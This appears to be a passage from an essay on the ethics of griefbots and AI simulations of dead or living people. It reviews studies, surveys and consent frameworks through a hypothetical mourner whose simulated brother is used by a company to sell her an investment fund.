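Kuch and colleagues' own experiments come closest to Ruth's situation, because the participants could see that they were listening to a virtual character. The researchers wanted to know how far a known person's voice affects the way listeners see the character. Listeners might only recognise the speaker and think of what they know about them. They might also credit the character with some of the speaker's traits. At the extreme, the voice might call the whole person to mind, so that listeners judge the character much as they would judge the speaker.

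In the first experiment, 17 students of one university lecturer rated the lecturer's personality, likability and competence from memory. They then rated a virtual character that spoke for about 14 seconds, once in a clone of the lecturer's voice and once in a clone of a voice they did not know. The face and the sentences stayed the same.

The second experiment did the same online with two social media content creators. Participants had to know the creator's real and artist names and to have watched or heard their material within the past three months. Of 208 people who began, 65 met all the conditions. They listened to trivia statements for about 43 seconds and also rated trust. The researchers had preregistered their hypothesis and analysis, and the people whose voices were used had given permission.

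For each trait, the researchers calculated a distance,

D = |P − C|,

where P is the participant's rating of the real person and C is their rating of the character. If the voice carries the person's traits over, D should be smaller with the familiar voice than with the unknown one.

Among the students, the gap from the real person was significantly smaller for likability (1.96 against 2.56, on a seven-point scale) and agreeableness (1.28 against 1.74, on a five-point scale). Competence and the other four personality traits showed no significant difference. Among the creators' followers, the gap was significantly smaller only for extraversion (1.02 against 1.19). Likability, agreeableness, competence and trust showed no significant difference.

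Even the extraversion result may be due to chance. The second experiment tested eight outcomes, each at the 5% level, with no correction for multiple tests. If the voice had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still come out significant about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). Kuch and colleagues suggest instead that extraversion is unusually easy to hear because it shows in loudness and liveliness. Their explanation is plausible but needs a replication.

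Participants' comments help explain the weak results. They mentioned recognizing the familiar voice 17 times, often noting how it differed from the original. They complained about the character's stiff face about equally often with either voice. They called the unknown voice natural or pleasant in five comments, and the familiar voice in only one. Participants seem to have compared the copy with the voice they knew and found it worse. By contrast, Kuch and colleagues cite earlier work in which users liked a robot more when its voice resembled their own, whether or not they noticed the resemblance.

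In *Implicit Assimilation and Explicit Contrast*, Forehand and Perkins (2005) studied advertising that paired brands with a celebrity's voice. When listeners could not identify the celebrity, those who liked the celebrity more also liked the brand more. When they could, those who liked the celebrity more said they liked the brand less, but this reversal appeared only when the researchers asked about the brand directly. This suggests another obstacle: people who notice a possible influence may correct for it, and overcorrect, in the opinions they state.

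This matters for copies of the dead, because an audience that knows the person has died will not mistake the copy for the original. In 2006, the food company ConAgra ran a commercial in which a virtual Orville Redenbacher, the popcorn entrepreneur who had died in 1995, danced to an MP3 player. A viewer who knew Redenbacher was dead might have liked him and still thought less of the brand for running the advertisement.

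It therefore remains unproven that people still trust a copy when they know it is one, but Kuch and colleagues have not ruled it out. They measured whether ratings of the character moved towards ratings of the person, which is not quite the same as whether people trusted the character more. The character also never asked anyone to do anything. A lecturer or a content creator is not much like a brother, and Kuch and colleagues say the effects may differ for family and close friends. They cite research that gives some reason to think so, in which people took an instant liking to a stranger who resembled someone dear to them.

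Ruth also reads Peter's words on a screen, where no stiff face or slightly wrong voice can put her off.

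## From 2016: chatbots modelled on the dead

Griefbots are the closest thing to Ruth's program that people already use. Small studies and users' own accounts give some idea of whether a mourner's attachment to the dead person carries over to the copy. There is much less evidence on whether anybody has used that attachment to influence a mourner's decisions.

### How griefbots began, and what they cost

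Eugenia Kuyda, who ran a chatbot start-up called Luka, built one of the first griefbots in 2016. A car had killed her friend Roman Mazurenko in Moscow the previous year, and she trained a program on thousands of his text messages so that people who missed him could write to it. Luka later made Replika, one of the best-known companion chatbots. In 2020 the game designer Jason Rohrer opened Project December, a website where customers could create a character using a general-purpose language model. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, used it to simulate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. He needed only a short description of her and a sample of her old messages.

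Customers of You, Only Virtual, a Californian company, upload messages and voice notes and fill in long questionnaires on topics such as their happiest and scariest memories, according to the University of Georgia's *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* HereAfter AI records people while they are alive so that relatives can later ask questions and hear answers in the person's voice. Super Brain, a Chinese company, says it can work from 30 seconds of audio or video. The marketing agency VML repeats that claim, along with a newspaper report that avatars of the dead cost as little as 20 yuan (about $3) in China. In the United States, re;memory charges $24 a month for three avatars and Séance AI charges $19.99 a month, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*.

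Many people don't need a special service to make a griefbot. Scientific American reports that some use Replika or Character.ai, which are meant for invented characters, and that others give instructions to ChatGPT or Gemini. The company that runs the model can still change how it behaves.

*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) distinguishes these programs from older memorials by their ability to produce new material. A dead person's social media page contains only what they left on it. A program that can produce new sentences makes manipulation much easier because it can, for example, recommend an investment fund while speaking as the dead person.

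A company that charges by the month has a motive to keep its customers, even if it has nothing else to sell. Mediafax's *Cum a schimbat inteligența artificială până și modul în care ne jelim* reports that You, Only Virtual offers free text chat and charges for features such as voice calls. Critics object that such a company profits from keeping customers connected to someone they have to let go. The University of Virginia School of Data Science's *How AI Is Changing the Way Humans Grieve* reports a related warning that designing for engagement could unintentionally encourage dependency. A subscription gives the company a reason to make it hard for Ruth to leave Peter, though not to interfere with her savings.

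### Three invented services

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, published three scenarios in May 2024 to show how griefbots could go wrong. They invented the companies but limited themselves to what was already technically and socially possible. Nowaczyk-Basińska explains the scenarios in Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*

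In one scenario, a woman uses a free service called MaNana to simulate her grandmother, who died long ago. She asks for the recipe for the carbonara they used to cook together, and the program suggests ordering the dish from a popular delivery company. Because the service is free, it has to earn its money elsewhere, in this case from advertisers. Nowaczyk-Basińska worries that griefbots could become a new place for sneaky product placement. As with Ruth's fund, the recommendation serves a business but is made in the voice of a dead relative.

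The damage here is small, perhaps the cost of a takeaway and some disrespect to the grandmother. But an operator could make small suggestions like this to many people without anyone complaining. Large companies have at least considered simulating dead users. The News International's *From loss to algorithm* quotes a Meta patent on using a language model to stand in for a user who is taking a long break or has died. The patent does not show that Meta has turned the idea into a product or plans to advertise this way.

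The scenario Nowaczyk-Basińska finds most dystopian involves a dying mother who leaves a griefbot to help her eight-year-old son grieve. The mother consents to the copy and gives it a kind aim, but after her death she cannot supervise it, and the company that runs it can change the terms or the program. A child may also not understand what he is talking to. Nowaczyk-Basińska adds that a family could use such a program to hide a parent's death from a child. He would then trust it because he thought it was the real person, as a mother does when she trusts a cloned voice on the telephone. She and Hollanek want age limits on these services until someone can show that they do not harm children.

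The remaining scenario concerns an elderly father who secretly pays for a 20-year subscription to a griefbot of himself, hoping it will comfort his adult children. After the funeral they start getting emails and notifications inviting them to talk to him. They never agreed to this, and they cannot simply cancel a contract he signed. The company already has his money, but it still has reason to get the children to use the service, and a message in their father's name is hard to ignore. Here the pressure starts before any of them has formed a bond with the program.

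Jed Brubaker, who co-wrote *Generative Ghosts*, told CBS News that generative ghosts differ from deepfakes because their makers do not intend to deceive anyone. That is probably true of most makers, but it does not rule out the carbonara scenario, because the woman in it knows she is using a program.

### Twenty minutes with a copy

Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, tested how people react to a griefbot given very little information. At the University of Colorado Boulder, they recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had each lost a relative or friend. Each participant filled in a short survey about the dead person's character and way of talking. A researcher gave the answers to the language model GPT-4, relayed the participant's messages to it, and copied its replies into a Zoom chat. Each participant chatted for about 20 minutes with a version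 that spoke as the dead person and about 20 minutes with one that spoke about them in the third person, in varying order.

The version that spoke as the dead person was usually more convincing. One woman said she could see and feel the person she had lost, and that she was getting closure she badly needed. Another participant, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, thanked the program for keeping the promise and asked it to come again.

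Denver7's *Would you talk to a deceased loved one using AI?* overstates the result when it reports that participants preferred this version "across the board". One woman found it "almost too real" and was more comfortable with the third-person narrator. The narrator also more closely resembled another participant's grandmother, who used to talk at people rather than with them.

Participants forgave factual mistakes more easily than wording that didn't sound like the dead person. The program got one man's stepfather's background right but called the man "champ", which his stepfather would never have done. According to Denver7, the man nearly ended the session. He told the researchers that once it sounded wrong he couldn't get back into it. Another participant was more tolerant when the program used Spanish phrases that her grandmother never used, though she said they spoiled the effect somewhat.

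Ruth might therefore forgive a mistake about their mother's kitchen sooner than a wrong nickname. This helps the company, because Peter may have written little about the kitchen, but his messages will contain most of the names he called her over eleven years. They also show how long his replies were and how he joked. One participant complained that the program's messages were too long and dry, more like email than texting. A company with the real messages could easily correct that.

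The third-person version also failed to keep people at a distance. It introduced itself as describing the dead person, but several participants immediately addressed it as "grandma" or "grandpa". One man wrote that he didn't know whether he was on the right path, and asked his grandfather what he would tell him. When the program answered in the third person, the man accepted that the answer sounded like his grandfather. So a notice reminding Ruth that she is not talking to Peter may do little to change her behaviour.

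That exchange comes closer than Kuch and colleagues' voice experiments to showing that people trust a copy they know is a copy. The man knew he was using a program and still asked it for guidance about his life. But Manning and colleagues did not test whether anyone followed the advice they received. Another participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how the program had thought to ask it. The question would suit almost anyone who looks after other people, so an operator could probably get a similar reaction without knowing anything private about the recipient.

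The study is small and its conditions were favourable. *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) points out that it left out people who were unwilling to meet a re-creation. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?* notes that a researcher reviewed each reply before the participant saw it, although Manning and colleagues say they edited only lightly. However, each reply took 60 to 90 seconds, and a commercial griefbot would be much faster. A single session cannot show whether a lasting attachment would form.

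### Months with a copy

Li and Lan (2026), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed 26 people in China for *Remember You*, in calls of 40 minutes to an hour. All had used a griefbot for at least a month, and half for more than six months. Most had simulated a parent or grandparent. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so they had usually written the description of the dead person themselves.

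Users did much to make chatbots modelled on the dead convincing. When a reply seemed unlike the dead person, they tended to correct it or excuse it and continue the conversation. One woman told the program, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way", when its answers did not sound like her father. A man whose simulated uncle forgot things decided that this was normal at his uncle's age. Another woman left private family matters out of what she told the program about her grandmother.

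This weakens one of the protections against harm. A copy has to convince only the recipient, and a bereaved recipient may correct its mistakes for the operator. With each correction, Ruth also gives the company information about Peter that wasn't in his messages.

Several accounts describe what looks like a bond. One woman called her simulated grandmother a crutch that could support her for a moment. Another felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the program felt like being forgiven, and she said it made her feel much better even though she knew it was not real. A man who showed the program new photographs of his village felt that the relationship was continuing as if the dead person were still alive. Some turned to the program because other people were tired of their grief. When one woman told a friend how she felt about her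 grandfather's death, the friend told her to move forward.

The case of the woman who felt forgiven is the most relevant to manipulation. She knew what the program was, and its words still changed how she felt about something important. Nobody was exploiting her guilt, but an operator who knew about it could have withheld the forgiveness, or offered it shortly before asking for a favour.

Users were aware of the risks. One man feared that he would treat the program as his friend and be hurt again when reminded that it was only an AI. Li and Lan found that this wariness often returned when the program made a mistake about the past, because the mistake broke the illusion. If so, more accurate griefbots would remove one thing that now helps people keep their distance.

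Li and Lan recruited on social media, where people who discuss digital mourning may be more enthusiastic about it than most. They acknowledge that this could explain the positive tone. They also had no comparison group. Their interviews support the claim that some people become attached to a copy of someone they loved, but don't show how common this is or whether the attachment would last after a request for money.

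### How a griefbot might harm a mourner

Clinicians worry most that the program interrupts grieving. Mary-Frances O'Connor, a psychologist at the University of Arizona who studies grief, explains the mechanism in an interview that Mediafax repeats. When people bond closely with someone, their brain comes to expect that the person exists even when they are out of sight. This works well while the person is alive, for example when a husband is away on a business trip. After a death, people remember the bad news and the funeral, but their attachment system still expects the person to be there. On this account, grieving is how the brain learns that the person is gone. A program that answers every evening in Peter's voice could slow that learning, because it keeps giving Ruth the response she ought to stop expecting.

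The objection to this is that healthy mourners also keep up a relationship with the dead, by visiting graves, keeping photographs or talking to the dead person in their heads. Psychologists call these relationships continuing bonds. Li and Lan think a griefbot could be part of healthy mourning if the user keeps some distance and treats it as a supplement. Justin Harrison, who founded You, Only Virtual, made a copy of his mother after doctors found she had terminal cancer. According to 24sata's *Umjetna inteligencija oživjela mi je majku, i dalje pričamo*, he told the Guardian that he talked to it often at first and now does so about once a month. That decline is roughly what one would hope to see, but Harrison sells the product and so has a reason to describe it favourably.

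O'Connor's account makes the risk plausible, especially soon after a death, but nobody has shown that griefbots cause it. The Colorado study is little help because only two of its 16 participants had lost the person within the past year, and three had lost them 20 years ago or more.

A griefbot can also cause a second loss if it stops working or changes. The company may close, raise its prices or replace the underlying model with one that no longer sounds the same. Some early customers faced this loss from the start because Project December gave each character a limited amount of conversation, after which it stopped permanently. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that companies develop sensitive procedures for retiring griefbots.

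There is little direct evidence on how people react to such an ending. But if Ruth would feel Peter's disappearance as a loss, the company has power over her even if it never threatens her. It could double the price, and she would realize that she might lose Peter if she didn't pay. The bond that makes a sudden ending painful also makes her a reliable customer, so the company would lose some income if it helped her leave.

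The third suspected harm is to memory. One of the women Li and Lan interviewed showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The program replied that it had been very windy that day, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman had no memory of this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the program had made it up, but she could no longer ask her grandmother.

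Helena Ward, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, named this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion" in a paper of November 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) summarises her argument at length. The distortion happens when a program's false statements about a dead person become part of how someone remembers that person or, at worst, replace the real memories.

Ward traces the risk to what she calls boundary conflation. A griefbot may repeat something the dead person wrote, guess what they would have thought, or make something up, all in the same familiar voice. She compares this to reading a biography of an author one knows well. The parts that match what the reader already knows make the new parts believable, and the text doesn't show which of those, if any, are invented. She adds that people tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, that they trust a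 source more when it responds to them, and that grief can impair their judgement. Even people who want only comfort from the program are exposed to this risk, because it still produces new claims about the dead person.

Ward accepts that memory is always partly a reconstruction. Relatives also tell stories that never happened, but a brother or sister who misremembers the windy day was at least alive at the time, and other relatives may be able to correct them. The program has only the photograph and whatever the user has told it. Ward also argues that the risk depends on design. A company could, for example, mark which of Peter's statements come from his messages, though this would probably make the simulation less convincing.

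The scarf illustrates the risk well but is weak evidence that the harm occurs, because the woman noticed that she could not place the memory. Other interviews show milder changes. One woman said her conversations had deepened memories of her grandmother that used to feel vague. Another was gradually forgetting her father's sternness because she did not want him to be like that, a distortion she chose. Experimental evidence from outside grief supports the mechanism. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a US study in which a chatbot slipped small errors into its conversations with users, who formed more false memories and recalled less correct information.

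Invented memories could also be used to manipulate people. If the program mentions in the second month that Peter had always meant to invest in a certain fund, Ruth may half remember him saying so by the fifth. Its recommendation of the fund would then seem to come from her brother, and she would need little persuading.

### Satisfied users and worried clinicians

The most widely repeated figures on griefbots seem to confuse people who used griefbots with people who used any kind of AI while grieving. 24sata, a Croatian news site, reports that a June 2026 survey found that only 6% of bereaved people had used griefbots, and that 97% of those users reported at least one benefit. The 97% matches a survey by Empathy, a company that sells bereavement support. But Empathy's press release gives that figure for the broader group, which could include someone who asked ChatGPT to help with paperwork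 or a eulogy. The release does not include the 6% figure, which therefore remains unconfirmed.

The survey covered 6,002 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who had experienced a loss, and its other results are less encouraging for griefbot companies. Most respondents rejected or felt uncomfortable with applications that recreate the dead. According to Empathy's page for the report, *Grief in the Age of AI*, 56% are comfortable with AI handling practical tasks such as paperwork, but only 23% with AI recreating a loved one's voice. *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age’* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a Canadian survey in which most respondents said they would not turn to a griefbot after losing a partner. However, people do not always do what they said they would when someone dies, and a company needs only the willing minority as customers.

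People who have tried griefbots speak of them much more warmly. All 16 participants in the Colorado study said they would use one again, according to Denver7. Several also said that a brother or father should never use one. One woman feared that her brother would become addicted to looking for an explanation he could not get from any answer. If most users think the danger is to somebody else, some of them are probably underestimating their own risk.

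Clinicians are far more pessimistic. The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) announced a poll of more than 770 counsellors and more than 2,000 members of the American Psychiatric Association, conducted with NBC's New York station. According to 24sata, over 85% of the psychiatrists and over 90% of the counsellors thought that AI agents imitating dead loved ones would probably disrupt healthy grieving. Marketa Wills, head of the psychiatrists' association, said that several publicised cases of people becoming too attached to chatbots had made the profession more cautious.

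Users describe how they felt during or soon after a conversation, while clinicians predict what will happen to other people. The users who agree to describe their experience are mostly those who wanted to try a griefbot. Empathy's measure is also very generous, since a person who felt better for a week and worse for the next year could truthfully report one positive impact. Clinicians have good reasons from grief theory for their predictions, but they mostly see mourners who are struggling, and few can have followed many griefbot users for long. Their agreement shows that concern is widespread in the profession, which is a reason for care, but it doesn't establish how much harm griefbots cause.

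Long-term effects are also hard to measure without a comparison group, because grief usually eases with time. If Ruth is sleeping better after a year with Peter, she might have improved anyway. If she is still in pain, that pain may be the reason she kept using the program rather than a result of it. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (2026), a systematic review, searched seven databases and included 30 articles, covering chatbots together with online groups, memorials, virtual reality and other digital support. The Colorado researchers have since begun further studies, including one on the mental health effects of talking to AI ghosts, according to Westword's *Artificial resurrection*.

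## From 2022: whose consent a simulated person needs

A mourner can say whether a griefbot helps, but the company's right to build it also depends on other people, starting with the person it imitates. In 2022, McIlroy-Young and colleagues examined this problem for mimetic models, their term for programs that imitate one specific person. They accept that such a model can deceive people into thinking it is the real person, but they argue that much of the harm would remain even if everyone knew which programs were copies and whom each one imitated.

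One of their examples is a tutoring business that builds a model of its most popular tutor. The parents know it is a model, and if they are just as happy with it, the owner may no longer need the tutor. They also ask what harm a teaching assistant suffers if students get into the habit of abusing a model of him. They point out that a good copy can damage a reputation more than a bad one, because people blame a crude copy's odd remarks on the software but may take an accurate copy's remarks as evidence of what the person is like.

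Their distinction between the creator and the operator matters for consent, though it makes little difference to manipulation. The creator needs the person's records, and the operator decides what to do with the finished model. A chess player might let a software firm model his games for a training app and never learn that a rival later rented the model to prepare against him.

### Practising against a copy

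Chess is a good test because the records are complete and usually public, and researchers have already built models of individual players from fairly small samples of their games. Someone preparing for a tournament could play such a model as often as time allowed, setting up particular positions to see how the opponent would respond and taking back moves that didn't work. They could even have a much stronger chess program play the model to look for weaknesses that no human would have thought to test.

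Players have always studied their opponents' old games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that practising against a model of an opponent is different because the model does the hard part. It predicts from past games what the opponent would do in a new position, and may do so better than a human could. When they wrote, it was still an open question whether this practice gives a player an advantage. If it does, a tournament becomes unfair when only one of the players has a model of the other.

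The chess player can hardly complain of betrayal, though, since opponents are expected to prepare. McIlroy-Young and colleagues think a first date is different. It is normal to ask a friend of your date what to talk about, but someone who has rehearsed the evening fifty times with a model of their date has an advantage that works better because the other person doesn't know about it. The other person agreed to dinner on the assumption that both of them would be working out what to say.

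### What the modelled person would have to agree to

Peter would have had to agree to three things before the company could fairly use him as it does. He would have had to let it keep his messages, giving up some privacy, and build a program that writes as he did, giving up some control over who speaks in his name. He would also have had to approve each use of the program, including selling investment funds to his sister. He might have been happy with the first two but appalled by the sale.

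*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) explains why agreeing to the use of records does not mean agreeing to everything a model might produce from them. In its example, a voice actor lets a company use recordings of him to narrate audiobooks, but the same model could make his voice deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice. The paper calls this the scope problem. People cannot be properly informed about outputs that nobody can list in advance. Records can also reveal things they do not state. The American retailer Target used an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products, and a father learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy after baby advertisements arrived. Eleven years of messages to a sister would support much more intimate guesses about Peter.

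Pistilli and Trevelin's other two problems arise after a person consents. The first is that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, removing that person's influence is difficult and expensive, so consent is easier to give than to withdraw. The model's output may also become training data for other models. The second, which they call the autonomy trap, is that a person who consents may help create something that later limits their own choices, such as a copy that changes how other people see them.

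They are right that blanket consent is worth little, but that doesn't rule out every kind of consent. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compare mimetic models to legal stand-ins such as a power of attorney. A woman who gives her son power of attorney can't foresee every decision he will make either, but her consent can still be valid because she knows roughly what the power is for and he is supposed to use it on her behalf. Peter could similarly have agreed to a program that told his sister stories from their childhood. He would not have known every sentence it would produce, but he would have known enough to object when it mentioned a fund.

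Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, similarly recommend that developers treat copies of people as tools for a particular context, such as medicine or memorials, rather than as general-purpose technology. This makes consent easier to give because there is less to foresee. Withdrawing consent is also more feasible for Peter than for someone whose photographs went into a huge training set. If the company only places his messages in the text that the model receives before each conversation, it can delete them in an afternoon. If it has trained the model on them, it may have to retrain it.

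Olteanu and colleagues offer a more detailed way to check who agreed to what. The 2026 version of their framework separates control into five areas, which are whether someone is simulated, which of their characteristics are simulated, how developers build the simulation, what it is used for, and who may interact with it. In each area, a person may have no control, be consulted, be included in the decision, be in control, or own the result. Peter has no control in any of the five areas. Ruth may feel in charge because she decided that the company would simulate him and chose the records, but the company alone decides what the program is for.

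The framework can miss manipulation because Olteanu and colleagues deliberately consider what a system is intended for and do not speculate about its developers' incentives beyond their stated goals. The company's stated goal is to comfort the bereaved, but its commission is an incentive. Someone could therefore fill in the whole framework honestly from the company's brochure and miss what harms Ruth.

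### Speaking for the dead

Most people think it wrong to break a promise to a friend just because the friend has died, and they expect others to respect their own wills. This suggests that Peter's consent still matters, though one could argue that it doesn't, since nobody can ask him now and he cannot suffer from anything the company does.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who in 2024 proposed conditions for acceptable copies of people, take a middle position. They think people keep some interest after death in how others use their likeness, though this interest probably weakens with time. So they think a developer should normally get consent while the person is alive or else wait. They mention a wait of about 70 years, which is how long copyright often lasts after a death, but they don't insist on that figure and they allow that there may be exceptions. If the wait were that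 long, Ruth would almost certainly die before she could talk to Peter.

Relatives could decide sooner. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, ask what should happen if the next of kin use a copy to promote a political cause that the dead person opposed. Ruth has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because she is both the relative giving permission and the customer. She may know better than anyone what Peter would have wanted, but she is also the person who most wants the answer to be yes.

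Kozlovski and Makhortykh study AI duplicates of Holocaust survivors, including one of Eva Kor. Josef Mengele experimented on her at Auschwitz when she was a child. In 1995 she publicly forgave the Nazis in her own name, which other survivors disputed. She recorded an interview for an interactive exhibit in 2016 and died in 2019. Visitors can still question her duplicate online, and the software plays whichever recorded answer fits best. If nothing fits, it plays a clip of Kor asking for another question or declining to comment.

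A version built on a language model could answer any question. Asked about the Rwandan genocide, it might recommend forgiveness, because Kor was known for it. But forgiving the people who hurt her did not commit her to a view about what Rwandans should do, and agreeing to an interview did not mean she consented to software generating that view for her. Kozlovski and Makhortykh doubt that survivors can give properly informed consent to such a system, because its answers are unpredictable, many survivors are very old, and some may want their story remembered so much that they do not think hard about the risks.

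Kozlovski and Makhortykh are less convincing on whether a duplicate should take a survivor's place. Some people hold that only a witness can give testimony. They reply that this dispute is becoming theoretical, since soon no survivors will be left and everyone will depend on recordings and written accounts. But in a recording, Kor herself is still speaking. A museum that already has the recording must decide whether to add answers she never gave, and her death is no reason to add them. Kozlovski and Makhortykh's proposal that the duplicate should mark which answers come from the testimony would help if visitors noticed the difference.

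Some of the dead were never old enough to consent. Olteanu and colleagues mention projects that recreate the voices and likenesses of dead or missing children to tell the stories of their abuse. One of these children died at 17 months, too young to have told the story. The purpose may be good, but adults alone choose the words and decide to use them.

### How living people feel about being copied

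If Peter were alive and working abroad, he could object for himself. In 2023 Lee, Ma and colleagues studied how people viewed AI clones, both as users and as the people copied. According to Olteanu and colleagues, the concerns ranged from misrepresentation to replacement and exploitation. The study's title includes "doppelganger-phobia" and "identity fragmentation", which suggests a worry about one's sense of self as well as about fraud.

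That worry can arise even when people ask for the copy themselves. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) concerns chatbots that imitate their users to support their mental health. It warns that a relationship with one's own clone may threaten a user's sense of individuality, especially in adolescents, who are still working out who they are. A clone that repeats a user's harsh thoughts about themselves could make those thoughts worse, and anyone else with access to it could exploit the user's identity. *Digital Doppelgangers* (2025) raises similar concerns about copying living people and adds that developers often use large amounts of personal data without explicit permission.

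These are mostly predictions and reactions to an idea, so they don't show how people feel after living with a copy for a year. People might become calmer with familiarity or angrier after a bad experience. Still, it is telling that Danaher does not want a copy of himself. He declined the opportunity on *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, after stressing how hard it is to limit the risks once a duplicate has been released.

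McIlroy-Young and colleagues raise a subtler effect on friendship. If a copy of a friend responds to someone's problems much as the friend would, that person may need the friend less. With Peter abroad, Ruth might get used to telling the program about her day and have nothing left to say when she calls him on Sundays. An operator could also make the copy more patient than Peter is, just as McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine people secretly making a model that answers their email more polite than they are. Peter would then have to compete with a more patient version of himself that is always available. Ruth can't consent to that on his behalf, however much she enjoys the conversations.

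### What the recipient has agreed to

Ruth has clearly agreed to some influence, since she hoped the program would comfort her and so change how she feels. But her consent is easy to overestimate because she signed up for the program and likes it.

People can even agree to pressure on a weak spot. A man might ask a program to nag him about smoking in his late father's voice because he knows he could never refuse his father. That may be unwise, but he knows what the pressure is for and chose it himself. Ruth's agreement to hear from Peter in the evenings doesn't cover the fund, just as agreeing to see a doctor doesn't mean agreeing to whatever the doctor is paid to prescribe.

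Pistilli and Trevelin draw three requirements for valid consent from medical ethics: the person must be capable of deciding, have adequate information and choose voluntarily. Ruth lacks the information unless the company has told her about its commission in a way she is likely to notice, and a line on page nine of the terms would not be enough. She is probably capable of deciding two years after the death, although the same contract might deserve more suspicion if she had signed it in the week of the funeral.

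Whether Ruth chooses voluntarily may change with time. In the first week she can cancel and lose very little, but by the fifth month cancelling the griefbot could feel like a second loss. Replika users faced a similar loss in February 2023, when its maker restricted erotic conversation after legal trouble with Italian regulators. Kozlovski and Makhortykh quote a user who compared the change to losing a best friend. Consent that Ruth gave before she became attached can't cover new terms, and if she consents afterwards, she does so when refusing has become hard.

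People who are emotionally attached can still consent. Ruth could validly lend money to a living brother because she loved him, but he would be the one asking, and he would get the money. When the program recommends the fund, her affection is for Peter but the request comes from the company. If she agrees because she thinks Peter would have advised it, she is acting on a reason the company made up.

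Her consent could still be valid despite her attachment if the company kept its request separate from the program. It could write to her about the fund in its own name, state the commission, and leave the program unchanged whatever she decided. The scheme would probably make much less money that way. As things stand, the company needs only to wait a few months before asking to get her agreement, whereas the AIs in the superintelligence stories got people to agree by rearranging their lives.

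A more faithful copy makes the difficulty worse. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for research on copies of personalities, concedes that a griefbot designed to be true to the dead person is also designed to be hard to disbelieve. It concludes that default settings should not make that choice for the mourner. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest ways to weaken attachment in museums and classrooms, such as limiting how often people can talk to a duplicate, stopping it from asking them questions, and giving it no memory of earlier conversations. A bereaved customer might reasonably hate all of these limits. Without that memory, Ruth would have to introduce herself to her simulated brother every evening. For someone in her position, it seems better to leave the bond alone and restrict what the company may do with it.

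### People in the archive

Peter's messages also contain information about other people. He may have told Ruth about a friend's debts, forwarded a message from an ex-girlfriend, or complained about their mother. None of these people expected a company to read this. Ruth's half of the conversation is probably there too, which gives the company eleven years of information about what worries her and what makes her give in.

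Philosophers and designers have said much less about the relatives and neighbours whom a survivor's testimony describes than about the person copied. *Identity from the Outside* mentions the ethics of modelled people and "their circles", and notes that detailed biographical records are among the most identifying data there are, but the specific concerns it lists are about the person copied and the bereaved. Kozlovski and Makhortykh sort the possible harms into those to survivors, to users, and to the people who develop or run a duplicate. They say their list is incomplete, and it omits these relatives and neighbours.

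Requiring everyone's consent would be impractical. A person's messages over eleven years might mention hundreds of people, some dead or impossible to find, and a single refusal would block the project. People also do not usually need everyone's consent to keep letters, show them to a sister, or write memoirs that mention their friends.

Unlike a letter in a drawer, though, the program can answer questions. Ruth could ask it whether Peter's friend ever paid back the money, and it might give a confident but false answer, which she might repeat. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that models of people can leak information unintentionally, and can reveal whose data they contain even after someone has removed the names. Protecting the friend's interests therefore depends a good deal on the company. It could train only on what Peter himself wrote, remove passages about other people's health or money,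 and make the program refuse to speculate about those people. With those precautions, asking every acquaintance for consent seems unnecessary, but the company still would not be entitled to use the friend's debts to sell the friend something.

### Five conditions, applied to Ruth

Danaher and Nyholm set out to find conditions that nearly everyone could accept, whatever their moral theory. They call a partial copy of a real person that acts with some independence a digital duplicate. As Kozlovski and Makhortykh lay out the proposal, making and using one is permissible if

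1. there is informed consent to its creation and its continuing use,
2. it does at least a little good,
3. people who deal with it know it is a duplicate,
4. somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks, and
5. the situation does not call for the real person to be present.

Meeting all of these conditions is meant to be enough to make a duplicate permissible. A duplicate that fails one might still be acceptable for some other reason.

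Ruth's program fails the first because Peter never agreed to it. It probably passes the second, since it comforted her for months before it mentioned money. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think the second is too weak for sensitive cases, and would ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The program passes the third because Ruth knows it is not Peter. The fifth is no obstacle because Peter is dead, but it might be if he were alive and sent the program to their mother's birthday.

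That leaves the duty to reduce risks, which the company plainly neglects. But this condition is vague, and the company could claim to meet it with a helpline and a warning about investments. The transparency rule has a more serious gap. It requires Ruth to know what she is talking to but does not explicitly require her to know who profits when she listens. If Peter had signed a form, the case against the company would depend mostly on how strictly someone read the fourth condition. Danaher and Nyholm could fairly answer that this condition is meant to prevent manipulation, among other risks. Even so, requiring the operator to disclose its aim would be safer.

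Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* makes a different criticism, that ethical conditions need enforceable legal rights behind them. This is certainly true for the dead, who can't sue. It also matters to Ruth, who may discover the commission only after moving the money.

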